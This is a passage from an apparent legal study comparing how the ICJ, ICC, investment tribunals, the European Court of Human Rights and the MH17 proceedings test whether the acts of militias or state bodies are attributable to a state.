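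This argument is narrower than Cassese's. Cassese would apply overall control to any organised armed group, including the contras. Al-Khasawneh could accept the result in *Nicaragua* and still find against Serbia. But his approach requires proof that Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs shared a criminal aim. He inferred genocidal intent from the pattern of killings across Bosnia. The majority thought the Bosnian Serbs could have achieved their war aims by expelling Muslims, and did not find a general plan to destroy them. Expulsion was also criminal, but the Court had jurisdiction only over genocide. Without a shared plan for genocide, the overall control test would not clearly apply to Srebrenica even on Al-Khasawneh's reasoning.

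Cassese's main criticism was that the Court had failed to examine practice, and he offered an example from after *Tadić*. In 2000 a UN working group on arbitrary detention considered whether Israel was responsible for a prison that a local militia, the South Lebanon Army, ran at Al-Khiam in southern Lebanon. Israel paid for weapons, trained some of the militia's soldiers and coordinated military activity with it, although each force had its own headquarters. The working group concluded that Israel's links with the militia appeared to meet the ICTY's criteria. Another UN body had therefore used overall control for something other than classifying a conflict. But a working group's report is modest evidence of what states accept as law, and the group took the test from recent case law rather than establishing it independently.

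Milanović argues that supporters of a looser rule bear the burden of proof, so the Court did not have to disprove overall control. In his view, Serbia was properly responsible for what its own leaders had failed to do. The ruling on prevention supports him, since Serbia still bore some responsibility for Srebrenica under the strict test. But the duty to prevent came from the Genocide Convention, and because the Court refused to award compensation, that duty was a limited substitute for attribution.

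The critics are strongest on the Court's thin account of customary law and its handling of the missing documents. They are less convincing when they assume that discrediting *Nicaragua* would make overall control the rule, because the ICTY had also largely devised its test itself.

### The Court's later cases

The ICJ has had few occasions since 2007 to apply its test to a foreign-backed armed group. In 2015 it dismissed Croatia's genocide claim against Serbia because Croatia had not proved genocidal intent, so the question of responsibility for committing genocide did not arise.

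In March 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur through its support for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The Emirates denied the accusation. The case could have shown how the Court now treats a government accused of backing a militia abroad, but the judges removed it from their list in May because the Emirates had not accepted the clause that gives the Court jurisdiction when they joined the Genocide Convention.

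In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. The wrong is the state's own lack of diligence, so nobody has to show that it controlled the companies.

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for genocide (van den Berg and Deutsch, *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population*, 2026). The case concerned a military operation in 2017 (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026). Myanmar's army is a state organ, so its acts are attributable to Myanmar without proof of control. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (International Court of Justice, 2026), the main headings on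 the duty not to commit genocide cover the Rohingya as a protected group, the acts against them and the intent behind those acts. None concerns attribution, which took up a large part of the reasoning on Srebrenica.

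## Which test criminal courts and arbitral tribunals used afterwards

The ICJ's 2007 judgment left open the possibility of using overall control to classify conflicts and effective control to determine state responsibility. Criminal courts and investment tribunals have since mostly followed this division, though they have said little about why, and the Red Cross objects to it.

### Two trials about Ituri

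Thomas Lubanga was president of the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC), which took power in September 2002 in Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court charged him with recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Classifying the conflict mattered less to him than it had to Tadić, because the court's statute makes this a crime in both international and internal wars. But the statute has a separate provision for each kind of war, so the judges had to choose one.

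The pre-trial judges thought the conflict had been international until 2 June 2003, because Uganda was occupying Ituri. The trial judges disagreed in March 2012. According to the extracts in Breitenbücher's *ICC, The Prosecutor v. Lubanga*, a case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, they held that an internal conflict can become international if some of the fighters act on behalf of another state. They called overall control "the correct approach" for deciding whether fighters do so (paragraph 541). They gave almost no reasons, except to repeat the ICTY's definition and note that the pre-trial judges had adopted it too.

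The judges then considered whether a state controlled each of the armed groups. Rwanda had the closest links to the UPC. It supplied uniforms and weapons, some of them dropped from the air, and trained UPC soldiers in both Rwanda and Congo. When Ugandan troops and local militias drove the UPC out of Bunia in March 2003, Lubanga and others went to Rwanda. One witness said he had been told that Rwanda ordered the UPC to capture Mongbwalu and promised help in return. Nobody corroborated this, and the judges found that it did not prove overall control, even with the other evidence.

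Uganda had also trained and armed the UPC before fighting against it, but the judges heard no evidence that it had helped to plan the UPC's operations. Gérard Prunier, an expert witness, described the conflict as a proxy war but thought Uganda had lost control of its proxies after August 2002. The Congolese government had sent some trainers and weapons to one of the UPC's enemies, but the judges considered this support too limited.

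Overall control is therefore harder to prove than its critics sometimes imply. A test based on support alone would probably have made Rwanda a party to Lubanga's war. The prosecutors' evidence did not establish that Rwanda helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as overall control requires. The judges were also more demanding than the ICTY had been in Čelebići, where forces that shared a strategy with the state met the test even though they chose their own tactics.

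Uganda's own troops were still in Ituri for much of the period, but the ICC judges held that their presence could make only the conflict between Uganda and the Congo international. The UPC's war with rival militias remained internal. The ICJ had already held Uganda responsible, as the occupying power in Ituri, for failing to prevent abuses by armed groups there. The rulings are compatible, because the ICJ was deciding what Uganda owed the inhabitants and the ICC was deciding which war Lubanga had recruited children for. Together they mean the same villagers could be living under foreign occupation and in the middle of an internal war.

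In March 2014 another trial chamber convicted Germain Katanga of war crimes and of murder as a crime against humanity over an attack on the village of Bogoro in February 2003. Katanga was a leader of one of the militias that fought the UPC. Like the *Lubanga* chamber, the trial chamber used the overall control test and found that the fighting among the armed groups was internal, although the pre-trial judges had again called it international.

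In both cases the judges applied the overall control test and ruled out an international conflict, so neither case shows how much planning by a foreign state would satisfy the test. But in 2022 a Dutch court found the test satisfied in the trial over the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine.

### Why the Red Cross wants a single test

The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the reasons that are missing from *Lubanga*. It wrote the standard commentaries on the 1949 Geneva Conventions in the 1950s and began publishing updated versions in 2016. The commentaries don't bind any court, but lawyers and armies consult them regularly.

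The updated commentaries prefer overall control partly because effective control relates to particular operations, so a court or commander using it to classify a war might have to reclassify the war for each operation. Suppose a militia captures one enemy soldier on Monday in a raid directed by a foreign state, and another on Tuesday in a raid it planned itself. The first captive might be a prisoner of war and the second might not, although both are held in the same cell. The Red Cross also thinks overall control better describes how states and armed groups deal with each other, since a group can be subordinate to a state that does not give orders for each attack.

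The commentaries would use overall control to decide state responsibility as well. Otherwise, they argue, some acts would fall under the law of international armed conflict even though no state could be held responsible for them. They acknowledge that the ICJ takes a different view.

The argument about reclassification is convincing, but only for classifying conflicts. Soldiers and guards need to know in advance which rules cover their prisoners. A court ruling on responsibility examines a particular act afterwards, and can decide who controlled it without changing anybody's status. The Red Cross's case for a single test therefore depends on whether it is acceptable for no state to be responsible for some of the crimes in an international war.

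### State-owned companies and foreign investors

Arbitrators who hear claims by foreign investors apply the law of state responsibility to very different facts. Typically, a company signs a contract with a state-owned body, gets into a dispute with it and then brings a claim against the state under an investment treaty. The treaty binds the state but not the body, so the investor has to show that the body's acts are attributable to the state.

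The investor can argue that the body is a state organ, or rely on Article 8 or Article 5 of the ILC's articles. Article 5 covers a body outside the state that the law entrusts with governmental authority, but only when the body uses that authority. Collecting motorway tolls might qualify, but cancelling a contract usually does not, because any business can do that.

In *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, Viñuales regards effective control as the well-established test under Article 8. One of the early awards he cites is *Jan de Nul v. Egypt*. Two Belgian companies that had won a 1992 contract to dredge parts of the Suez Canal alleged that the Suez Canal Authority, an Egyptian agency, had misrepresented the size of the job (Vis-Dunbar 2008, *Belgium dredging companies fail in arbitration against Egypt*). The tribunal would attribute the authority's conduct to Egypt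 only if the state had controlled both the authority in general and the particular act. The companies lost their claim for $80 million.

The tribunal in *Hamester v. Ghana* was just as strict in 2010. A German investor and Ghana's state cocoa board, Cocobod, were partners in a cocoa-processing company and fell out, partly over a 2001 price agreement. The arbitrators examined each of the board's acts separately. They saw negotiations over the price of cocoa as ordinary commerce, and did not regard a general government policy on fair cocoa distribution as an instruction to the board. Nor did they think the government had effective control of the board just because it knew about the dispute and discussed it with both sides. According to the Daily Post's *Ghana wins arbitration dispute with German investor*, which relays an official statement, the tribunal found that the board's acts over the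 price agreement were not attributable to Ghana. It also found that Ghana's acts in connection with police investigations had not violated the treaty.

Tribunals may have gone further than the ICJ by asking for general as well as specific control. In 2007 the Court did not require Bosnia to prove a general relationship of dependence in addition to control of the operation. A government can hire an independent contractor for a single job without controlling the rest of its business, and if it orders the contractor to break a treaty, the order should be enough for attribution. Viñuales accepts the requirement of general control, but concedes that attribution depends on specific control. He also treats instructions as part of the effective control test and says they are not enough without effective control. This is hard to reconcile with Article 8 and the ICJ's judgment, which both put "or"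 between instructions and control.

Investors can succeed under the strict test. In *EDF v. Romania*, the transport ministry controlled two companies that held shares in a third. The tribunal found that the ministry had used this control to make the third company end or not renew its arrangements with the investor, and to auction commercial space at Bucharest's Otopeni airport instead. The ILC's commentary describes this situation, in which a state uses its ownership of a company to bring about a particular result.

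### General Musharraf's clearance

*Bayindir v. Pakistan* left the most room for a looser test. Bayindir, a Turkish construction company, was building a motorway for Pakistan's National Highway Authority, which expelled it from the site in 2001. Bayindir claimed $494.6 million plus interest, arguing that the government, and ultimately General Pervez Musharraf, the country's military ruler, had really made the decision to expel it.

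In *Bayindir v. Pakistan, Award* (2009), the tribunal first ruled out two easier ways to attribute the authority's conduct to Pakistan. It found that the authority was not a state organ because it had its own legal personality and could own property and sue in its own name. The authority had governmental powers, including the power to levy tolls and eject trespassers, but on balance the arbitrators were not persuaded that it had used such powers against Bayindir.

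The tribunal nevertheless attributed the authority's conduct to Pakistan under Article 8. At a meeting on 12 April 2001, Musharraf cleared the authority's chairman to use the contract's remedies, including termination. The minister of communications testified that the authority could not have ended the contract without some guidance from higher up. Pakistan replied that the clearance concerned only the diplomatic fallout, and that the government had become involved partly because Bayindir kept asking it to. The tribunal held that every act Bayindir complained of followed directly from a decision the government had expressly cleared.

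The arbitrators acknowledged in paragraph 130 that cases about foreign armed intervention or international crimes might require a different level of control. They thought the approach in those fields was "not always adapted to the realities of international economic law" and should not prevent attribution if the facts of an investment dispute justified it.

Viñuales objects that clearance is permission, not an instruction. A body that asks permission came up with the idea itself, and the person who grants it may not know the details. He also cites the ICJ's refusal in 2007 to change the rules of attribution according to the type of wrong. At most, he would defend the result because Musharraf personally held so much power. Otherwise, every act in a dictatorship might be attributed to the state, on the assumption that nothing happens there without approval.

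His criticism is mostly right, though the tribunal had more support than he acknowledges. It quoted the ILC's commentary on Article 8, which refers to conduct a state has "in fact authorized". But the commentary's examples are people whom a government recruits or sends on a mission, and the phrase does not easily cover a body that had hired a road-builder and asked whether it could act under its own contract.

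The *Bayindir* tribunal relied on the government's part in one decision, the termination, rather than on its general power over the authority, so the case did not bring overall control into investment law. According to the claimant, the authority's founding law gave control of it to Pakistan's prime minister and two other ministers, so a test of general control might have covered everything the authority did. The arbitrators loosened the ICJ's test by accepting a weaker form of government involvement, but they still tied that involvement to the act in dispute.

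The tribunal dismissed Bayindir's whole claim, so Pakistan owed no damages despite the more generous approach to control. IISD's *Claim by Turkish investor against Pakistan over highway project dismissed* (2009), a research institute's report, explains why part of the claim failed. Bayindir relied on a press release saying that many of the authority's projects were late, and argued that it was the only contractor to be expelled. The tribunal found this far too little evidence for a meaningful comparison with other foreign companies, and did not consider the local contractors to be in a similar situation.

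The tribunal in *Ortiz v. Algeria* (2020) required more than overall control to attribute a company's acts to a state. A Spanish company had complained of three acts by its partner, a state-owned construction firm. The arbitrators were ready to accept, "at a pinch", that Algeria had overall control of the firm, since it owned all the shares. But they did not attribute the acts to Algeria, because they found no convincing evidence that it had instructed, directed or specifically controlled any of them. Their reasoning matches the ICJ's, although by overall control they meant an owner's power over a company, not help in planning military action.

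Viñuales thinks that the tribunal in *Strabag v. Libya*, also from 2020, was less careful and confused effective control with complete dependence. According to a law-firm guide published by Lexology, arbitrators affirm the ILC's rules but often give weight to ownership, financing and managerial influence. The guide still cites *Bayindir* as a sign that the required level of control may differ in investment cases. Investment tribunals usually apply the strict test, but an investor's lawyer can argue for a looser one.

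### A party to the war but not to the crime

The division of labour is awkward because a foreign state's involvement can make a killing a grave breach even when the killing is not attributable to that state. Suppose a state arms a militia in a neighbouring country and helps to plan its campaign. Under overall control, the two countries are in an international armed conflict, so if one of the militia's units kills captured soldiers on its own initiative, the killers can be guilty of a grave breach. But if the neighbour sues the foreign state over the killings, the court would not attribute them to that state, because it did not control that operation.

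The best argument that this is incoherent comes from the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 12 of the Third Convention, prisoners of war are in the hands of the enemy power, not of the individuals or units that captured them, and that power is responsible for their treatment. If the militia's captives are prisoners of war, some state must be holding them. Article 91 of the 1977 protocol on international armed conflicts goes further and makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A court that treats the militia as fighting for the foreign state, but attributes the militia's crimes only to the militia, seems to apply only part of the law it has declared applicable.

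Classifying a conflict and attributing conduct to a state serve different ends. Erring towards calling a conflict international gives more people prisoner-of-war status or other protection, whereas erring towards attribution condemns a government for murders it neither ordered nor controlled. It therefore makes sense to accept a looser link between the state and the group where the main effect is to protect captives. Even if a court does not attribute the group's acts to the state, it can still hold the state responsible for breaching its own duties in its dealings with the group, which is partly why Álvarez Ortega defends the ICJ's strict tests.

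Article 12 may supply such a duty. A court could find that a state failed to secure decent treatment for prisoners held on its behalf without finding that it killed them, much as the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. This would narrow the gap that worries the Red Cross but not close it, because a court would still need jurisdiction over the claim, and finding that a state failed to protect prisoners is less serious than finding that it killed them.

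Article 91 is harder to explain away because it makes a party responsible for everything its armed forces do. Whether it applies to a militia under overall control depends on whether the militia belongs to those forces. The *Lubanga* judges encouraged the conclusion that it does, more than they needed to, by asking whether the armed groups were "agents or 'proxies'" of a state, which sounds like a question about attribution. If a group is a state's agent when it attacks a town, it is odd to say that it is not the state's agent when it shoots the prisoners it took there.

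A court could avoid this by treating overall control as a measure of how deeply a state is involved in a war, and judging the militia's crimes separately. But like Shahabuddeen's approach in *Tadić*, this does not explain why the militia's captives are in the foreign state's hands. The ICTY's majority could explain that only by treating the army as part of the foreign state, and this makes it hard to deny that the state is responsible for the army's crimes.

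States could also settle the matter with a special rule of attribution for armed conflict, which Article 55 of the ILC's articles allows. Overall control would then apply to both questions in wartime, as the Red Cross wants, and effective control elsewhere. Milanović (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, finds such rules rare and always controversial, and thinks there may be none at all if courts insist, as the ICJ did in 2007, that states must have expressed them clearly. He also finds it difficult to justify a special rule for one subject, such as terrorism, but not for another, such as genocide.

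His objection also applies to *Bayindir*, since the tribunal cited no agreement among states on a lower threshold for investment disputes. It is weaker against a rule for armed conflict, because states did negotiate and ratify Article 91. But Article 91 sets no level of control at which a foreign militia becomes part of a state's armed forces, so a court that relied on it would still have to choose a test.

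## The European Court of Human Rights and flight MH17

Unlike the courts in The Hague, the European Court of Human Rights asks about control to decide whether people fall within a state's jurisdiction. States owe the rights in the European Convention to "everyone within their jurisdiction", which can include people in territory a state controls abroad. For years the court described that control in words that lawyers could also read as a ruling on attribution.

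### Northern Cyprus and Transdniestria

Turkey had more than 30,000 troops in northern Cyprus when the court decided *Loizidou* in December 1996. The judges found that Turkey had effective overall control of the area, so they thought it unnecessary to ask whether it exercised "detailed control" over the Turkish Cypriot administration. They held Turkey responsible for the administration's policies and concluded that people affected by those policies were "therefore" within Turkey's jurisdiction.

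This reverses the usual order, in which a court settles jurisdiction first and then asks who committed the breach. The court's reasoning could mean that Turkey had taken over the territory and so had to protect everyone's rights there, and that it broke this duty when Titina Loizidou could not reach her land, whoever was stopping her. It could also mean that the Turkish Cypriot administration's acts counted as Turkey's own. Turkey lost on either reading, so the court did not have to choose.

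In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), the Cypriot government complained about missing people, the homes of displaced Greek Cypriots and the treatment of those who had stayed in the north. The court held Turkey responsible for the acts of its own soldiers and officials, and also for those of a local administration that survived because of Turkish military and other support. The judges said that Turkey's jurisdiction extended to the whole range of Convention rights, and that violations of those rights were "imputable" to it, an older word for attributable. They also worried that people in the north would otherwise lose the Convention's protection, because Cyprus could not enforce it there. That is a reason for Turkey to have duties in the north, but it doesn't show that Turkey committed every violation.

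The court went further in *Ilaşcu v. Moldova and Russia* (2004). Transdniestria, a strip of eastern Moldova, had broken away in 1991 and 1992 with Russian support. Separatists imprisoned Ilie Ilaşcu and three other men, and a separatist court sentenced Ilaşcu to death. Russian soldiers had taken part in the arrests and handed the men over to the separatist police. The judges also held Russia responsible for the years of imprisonment that followed, because Transdniestria was under the "effective authority, or at the very least under the decisive influence" of Russia and survived through Russian military, economic, financial and political support.

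Influence and survival are much looser criteria than either Hague court had used for attribution, since even the ICTY required more than support.

Lawyers have read these cases as being about either attribution or jurisdiction. The ICTY's appeal judges cited *Loizidou* in support of overall control, and Cassese defended them by pointing out that the European Court had held Turkey responsible for the local administration's acts without requiring proof that Turkey controlled each one. The International Law Commission cited the case in a footnote on how much control attribution requires. Milanović thought the case was about jurisdiction and so could not support any test of attribution.

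Milanović's reading makes better sense of the law, although the word "imputable" supports Cassese's. Control over an area does not establish who acted there. The ICJ treated Uganda's duties as the occupier of Ituri separately from the rebels' acts, and a human rights court can reason in the same way about an administration in occupied territory.

### Catan and Jaloud separate the questions

Russia's argument in *Catan v. Moldova and Russia* (2012) led the court to distinguish its test for jurisdiction from the ICJ's test for attribution. Separatist authorities in Transdniestria had forcibly closed schools that taught in Moldovan using the Latin alphabet. Relying on the ICJ's 2007 judgment, Russia argued that it could not be in effective control unless the separatist government was an organ of the Russian state. The judges replied that the ICJ had been deciding when conduct is attributable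 to a state, whereas they were deciding whether the pupils and their parents were within Russia's jurisdiction. They added that their test for jurisdiction had "never been equated" with the test for responsibility under general international law.

This avoided a conflict with the ICJ but left a gap in the court's reasoning. The court found no evidence that Russian agents had taken part in the measures against the schools, or that Russia approved of the separatists' language policy. Russian mediators had helped to get the schools reopened. The court still held Russia responsible for violating the right to education, because the separatist administration could not have survived without its support.

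Under the ILC's articles, Russia would be responsible only if the closures were attributable to it or if it had broken a duty of its own, for example by not using its influence to prevent them. The court did not say which ground it relied on. It had distinguished jurisdiction from attribution, but after finding that Russia had jurisdiction, it held Russia responsible without deciding whether the closures were attributable to it.

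In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), the judges dealt with attribution under a separate heading. Azhar Sabah Jaloud, a young Iraqi, died in April 2004 when a Dutch lieutenant fired at the car he was in as it passed through a checkpoint. The Netherlands was not an occupying power in Iraq, but its troops commanded and supervised the people at the checkpoint, so Jaloud was within its jurisdiction. The judges repeated the passage from *Catan* and then briefly held that the acts and omissions were those of Dutch soldiers and officials. Attribution was easy because soldiers and officials are state organs, so the case did not show how the court would treat a separatist militia.

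A state can also clearly carry out an attack without owing the victims anything under the Convention. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the court held that Russia had no jurisdiction over its own military operations during five days of fighting in 2008, because two armies were struggling for control in a "context of chaos". The soldiers were clearly Russia's, but this did not help the victims without jurisdiction. *Catan*, by contrast, had found jurisdiction without dealing with attribution.

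### The destruction of flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when a missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine. All 283 passengers and 15 crew died, including 196 Dutch citizens, 43 Malaysians and 38 Australian citizens or residents, according to UN Geneva's *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible* (2025). Investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine concluded that the missile came from a Buk launcher, a mobile anti-aircraft system. They found that the launcher had been brought from Russia to a farm field in an area held by separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR).

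Russia denied involvement. Investigators have never publicly established who was in the launcher's crew or who gave the order to fire, and in February 2023 they suspended their work without enough evidence for further prosecutions. The crew's identity matters for attribution because, if they were Russian soldiers, the launch was an act of Russian state organs. If they were separatists, a court would need a test for connecting them with Russia, and effective control of the launch would be very hard to prove.

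### Overall control in a Dutch courtroom

In November 2022 the Hague District Court convicted three men in their absence of murder and of causing the aircraft to crash, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. They were Igor Girkin, a Russian who had been the DPR's defence minister; Sergey Dubinskiy, also Russian; and Leonid Kharchenko, a Ukrainian. The court acquitted a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov, and awarded the victims' relatives more than €16 million. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and none of the three men has served any of his sentence.

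The judges had to classify the conflict because soldiers in an international armed conflict can have combatant immunity, which protects them from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Like the International Criminal Court, they applied the overall control test. They found that from mid-May 2014 Russia had financed, supplied and trained the DPR's forces, and also coordinated their military activities and given them instructions, which made the conflict international.

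In the Dutch case, Russia's control was enough to make the war international, but it did not make the defendants lawful Russian combatants, so the judges denied them immunity. To count as lawful combatants, the DPR's fighters had to belong to Russia's armed forces, but Russia had always refused to accept responsibility for them, and the defendants had denied serving Russia. The Israeli military court whose 1969 decision the ICTY's judges cited in *Tadić* had reasoned similarly.

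The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military plane. This did not help the defendants, because they had no immunity and shooting down a military plane would also have been murder. The case is the clearest example so far of a court using overall control as the ICJ had allowed in 2007, to classify a conflict in a trial of individuals. The judges did not need to decide whether Russia itself was responsible for the launch, and had no power to hold it liable.

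### From territory to dependence at Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights joined the Dutch complaint against Russia over MH17 to Ukraine's wider complaints about the war. In January 2023 it declared most of the complaints admissible, finding that Russia had jurisdiction over the separatist areas from 11 May 2014 because it effectively controlled them. The launch site and the crash site were both in those areas.

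The court delivered its judgment on the merits on 9 July 2025. Some of Ukraine's complaints concerned shelling and missile strikes on land that Ukraine still held, so Russia's control over territory was not enough to establish jurisdiction over them. According to *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025), France and the United Kingdom, which had intervened in the case, urged the court to stay close to *Georgia v. Russia (II)*. The court instead found that Russia's attacks were extensive and strategically planned rather than chaotic, and that by carrying them out to seize territory, Russia had exercised authority and control over the people they affected.

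The Court then considered attribution separately. Khachatryan concludes that it treated the separatists as de facto organs of Russia because they were completely dependent on Russia. Other commentators read the judgment as basing attribution on Russia's control of territory.

Paragraphs 362 to 366 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* give some support to both readings. Paragraph 362 deals with the Russian military, whose acts are plainly attributable to Russia. Paragraph 363 begins with the 2023 decision, in which the court had held Russia answerable for what separatists did "in the areas under the effective control of the Russian Federation". Taken alone, this wording suggests that control of territory was the basis for attribution.

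The rest of the paragraph gives different reasons, none of which is control over territory. Russia had "wholly devised" the strategy and tactics behind all the separatists' hostilities, and had given them direct and critical combat support from the start. The separatists were "completely dependent" on its military, political and economic support, and were "a mere instrument of that State". "For these reasons", the judges equated them with de facto organs of Russia from 11 May 2014, within the meaning of Article 4 of the ILC's articles, which covers state organs.

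The scope of the ruling supports the same conclusion. Paragraph 366 attributes to Russia "all acts and omissions" of the armed separatists, wherever they committed them. The attribution had to be this broad because the complaints included attacks on places where, as the judges had just said, Russia lacked effective control. Attribution limited to events inside separatist territory could not have covered a separatist shell landing on a town held by Ukraine.

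Khachatryan is therefore right about the 2025 judgment, but the territorial reading fits the earlier decision, at least as the court summarised it in 2025. The court obscured the change by writing that it "was persuaded" by these reasons from 2014 onwards, as though dependence had always been its ground. It did not explain how the two grounds relate.

The Court added in paragraph 364 that the separatists became official organs of Russia once Russia formally took them into its armed forces. It did not need to decide when that happened, because their acts were already attributable to Russia.

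### How close this comes to the ICJ

The court moved substantially towards the ICJ's scheme. In *Catan* it had avoided the ICJ's tests by saying that it was answering another question, but in 2025 it answered the ICJ's question in almost the ICJ's words. The reference to dependence "on the one side" and control "on the other" comes from paragraph 109 of *Nicaragua*, and the warning about proxies whose independence is "purely fictitious" closely follows the ICJ's 2007 judgment. Yet the judges cited no ICJ ruling in paragraphs 362 to 366. Khachatryan wonders whether this could be the court's own "*Nicaragua* moment", but he means its willingness to confront proxy warfare and does not discuss how closely it followed the ICJ on attribution.

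The judges may have applied the complete dependence test less strictly than the ICJ. They had a good deal of evidence. Senior Russian military figures had held command posts in the separatist groups from the start, and Girkin had planned strategy and coordinated the forces of the two self-declared republics. Russia had sent instructions on a range of strategic issues and supplied weapons on a large scale, including the Buk that shot down MH17. When the separatists were losing ground in the summer of 2014, Russia sent artillery at their request and fired across the border to support them.

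Some of these findings show less than total control. The 2023 decision described Moscow's political leaders as having "significant influence" over military strategy, which falls far short of a strategy "wholly devised" by Russia. The separatists' requests for artillery show how badly they needed help, but also that they sometimes took the initiative. On 7 May 2014 President Vladimir Putin publicly asked them to postpone a referendum on self-rule. They held it on 11 May, the date from which the court treated them as Russian organs. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ had treated such disagreements as evidence against complete dependence. Putin's request may have been for show, but the European court's passage on attribution does not discuss it.

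The two courts also treated missing evidence differently. Russia took no part in the merits stage at Strasbourg. The European Court held that Russia had broken its duty to cooperate, drew inferences from the limited access given to independent monitors, and noted that Russia had never explained its military decisions. In 2007, the ICJ had drawn no conclusions from Serbia's blacked-out documents. A demanding legal test is easier to meet if judges can count a government's silence against it.

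The judges did not reject overall control in these paragraphs either. They did not need to, because a group that meets the test of complete dependence would almost always meet the overall control test too. It remains uncertain how they would attribute the acts of a more independent group, such as the Transdniestrian authorities in *Catan*.

For MH17, the finding meant that Russia was responsible whether a Russian officer or a separatist had fired the missile. The court held that Russia had violated the right to life through the launch and by failing to reduce the danger the Buk posed to civilian aircraft. It found further violations in Russia's failure to investigate, its use of fabricated information and the suffering this caused the relatives. It postponed its decision on compensation. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the ruling "null and void", according to the American Society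 of International Law.

### The terrorism case and the aviation council

Ukraine had already raised MH17 at the ICJ, in a case it brought against Russia in 2017 under a treaty against the financing of terrorism. According to *The MH17 Judgment and Its Legal Implications*, Ukraine argued that Russia had failed to prevent terrorist acts by its proxies, including the destruction of the aircraft. The ICJ held in 2019 that the treaty does not cover financing by a state itself, so Ukraine had to rely on Russia's duty to act against other people who finance terrorism.

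On 31 January 2024, the International Court of Justice (2024) held that "funds" in the treaty means money and other financial resources, not weapons, so supplying a Buk was outside the treaty. It found only that Russia had failed to investigate people whom Ukraine suspected of financing terrorism. The Court rejected the MH17 claim, as The Nightly's *International Court of Justice throws out Ukraine’s MH17 and reparations claims* reported, but did not decide whether the launch was attributable to Russia.

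Australia and the Netherlands used a different treaty, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Article 3 bis of the Convention prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In March 2022 the two countries complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Its Council is made up of member states and can decide disputes under the Convention. Russia withdrew from the case in June 2024, saying that the Council had no jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

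On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations. The UK Government's *MH17* statement describes the majority as clear. ICAO (2025) announced that this was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between states. The Council issued its reasoned decision on 30 June and found a breach of Article 3 bis. It left reparation for later.

The table compares what each body decided.

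| Body | Question | Test used | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague District Court, 2022 | Was the conflict international, so that the accused might have combatant immunity? | Overall control | International, but no immunity | Life sentences for three absent men |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2023 | Were people in separatist areas within Russia's jurisdiction? | Effective control of territory | Yes, from 11 May 2014 | The MH17 complaint could proceed |
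| ICJ, 2024 | Did Russia fail to act against the financing of terrorism? | None for attribution, since weapons are not "funds" | Not in connection with MH17 | Claim over MH17 dismissed |
| ICAO Council, 2025 | Did Russia breach the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft? | Article 3 bis, with attribution now disputed on appeal | Yes | Reparation left for later, and the decision is under appeal |
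| European Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Were the separatists' acts attributable to Russia? | Complete dependence | Yes, from 11 May 2014 | Russia violated the right to life, with compensation still to be decided |

The bodies in the table did not contradict each other about Russia. The Dutch court used the ICTY's test and the European Court used one close to the ICJ's, and both found a very strong Russian role. The facts were probably strong enough to satisfy either test, so they do not show which test is better.

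### Russia's appeal to the ICJ

Russia appealed against the Council's decision on 18 September 2025, in the first case it has brought at the ICJ. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, explains that the Chicago Convention is the only treaty in force that lets states appeal to the ICJ against another international body's decision. Earlier appeals concerned only preliminary objections. This time the ICJ can reverse a ruling on the merits, and its own decision will be final. The ICJ could therefore change the Council's conclusion on attribution, a power it never had over the ICTY's conclusions.

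If Russia wins its main argument, the International Court of Justice would not need to address the separatists. Russia argues that the ICAO Council had no jurisdiction because the Chicago Convention does not cover armed conflicts. It relies on Article 89, under which the treaty does not affect the "freedom of action" of states in case of war. According to ASIL, Russia's fallback arguments challenge the standard of proof, the Council's handling of evidence, the attribution of conduct and the scope of the Council's powers.

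The Council thought that Article 89 protects military operations that comply with humanitarian law. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state cannot use the article to escape its duties in a war it started by aggression, but he concedes that no authoritative body has found Russia to be the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. He also reads "war" as an armed conflict between states. If the judges agree, it would be awkward for Russia to rely on Article 89, because it has always denied being a party to the fighting in 2014. The Dutch court classified that fighting as international only because Russia controlled the DPR's forces.

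Russia also objects that the Council deferred to reports by the joint investigation team and the Dutch Safety Board, even though the Netherlands, one of Russia's opponents, took part in both investigations. Foysal expects the ICJ to re-examine the facts as well as the law, while perhaps giving some weight to the Council's view of the reports.

The case was still pending in November 2026. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, said that month that it had reached the merits stage and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Article 86 of the Convention does suspend such decisions during an appeal. The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026) reports that the Netherlands has spent more than €220 million on the disaster, and blames Russia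 for delaying the compensation proceedings.

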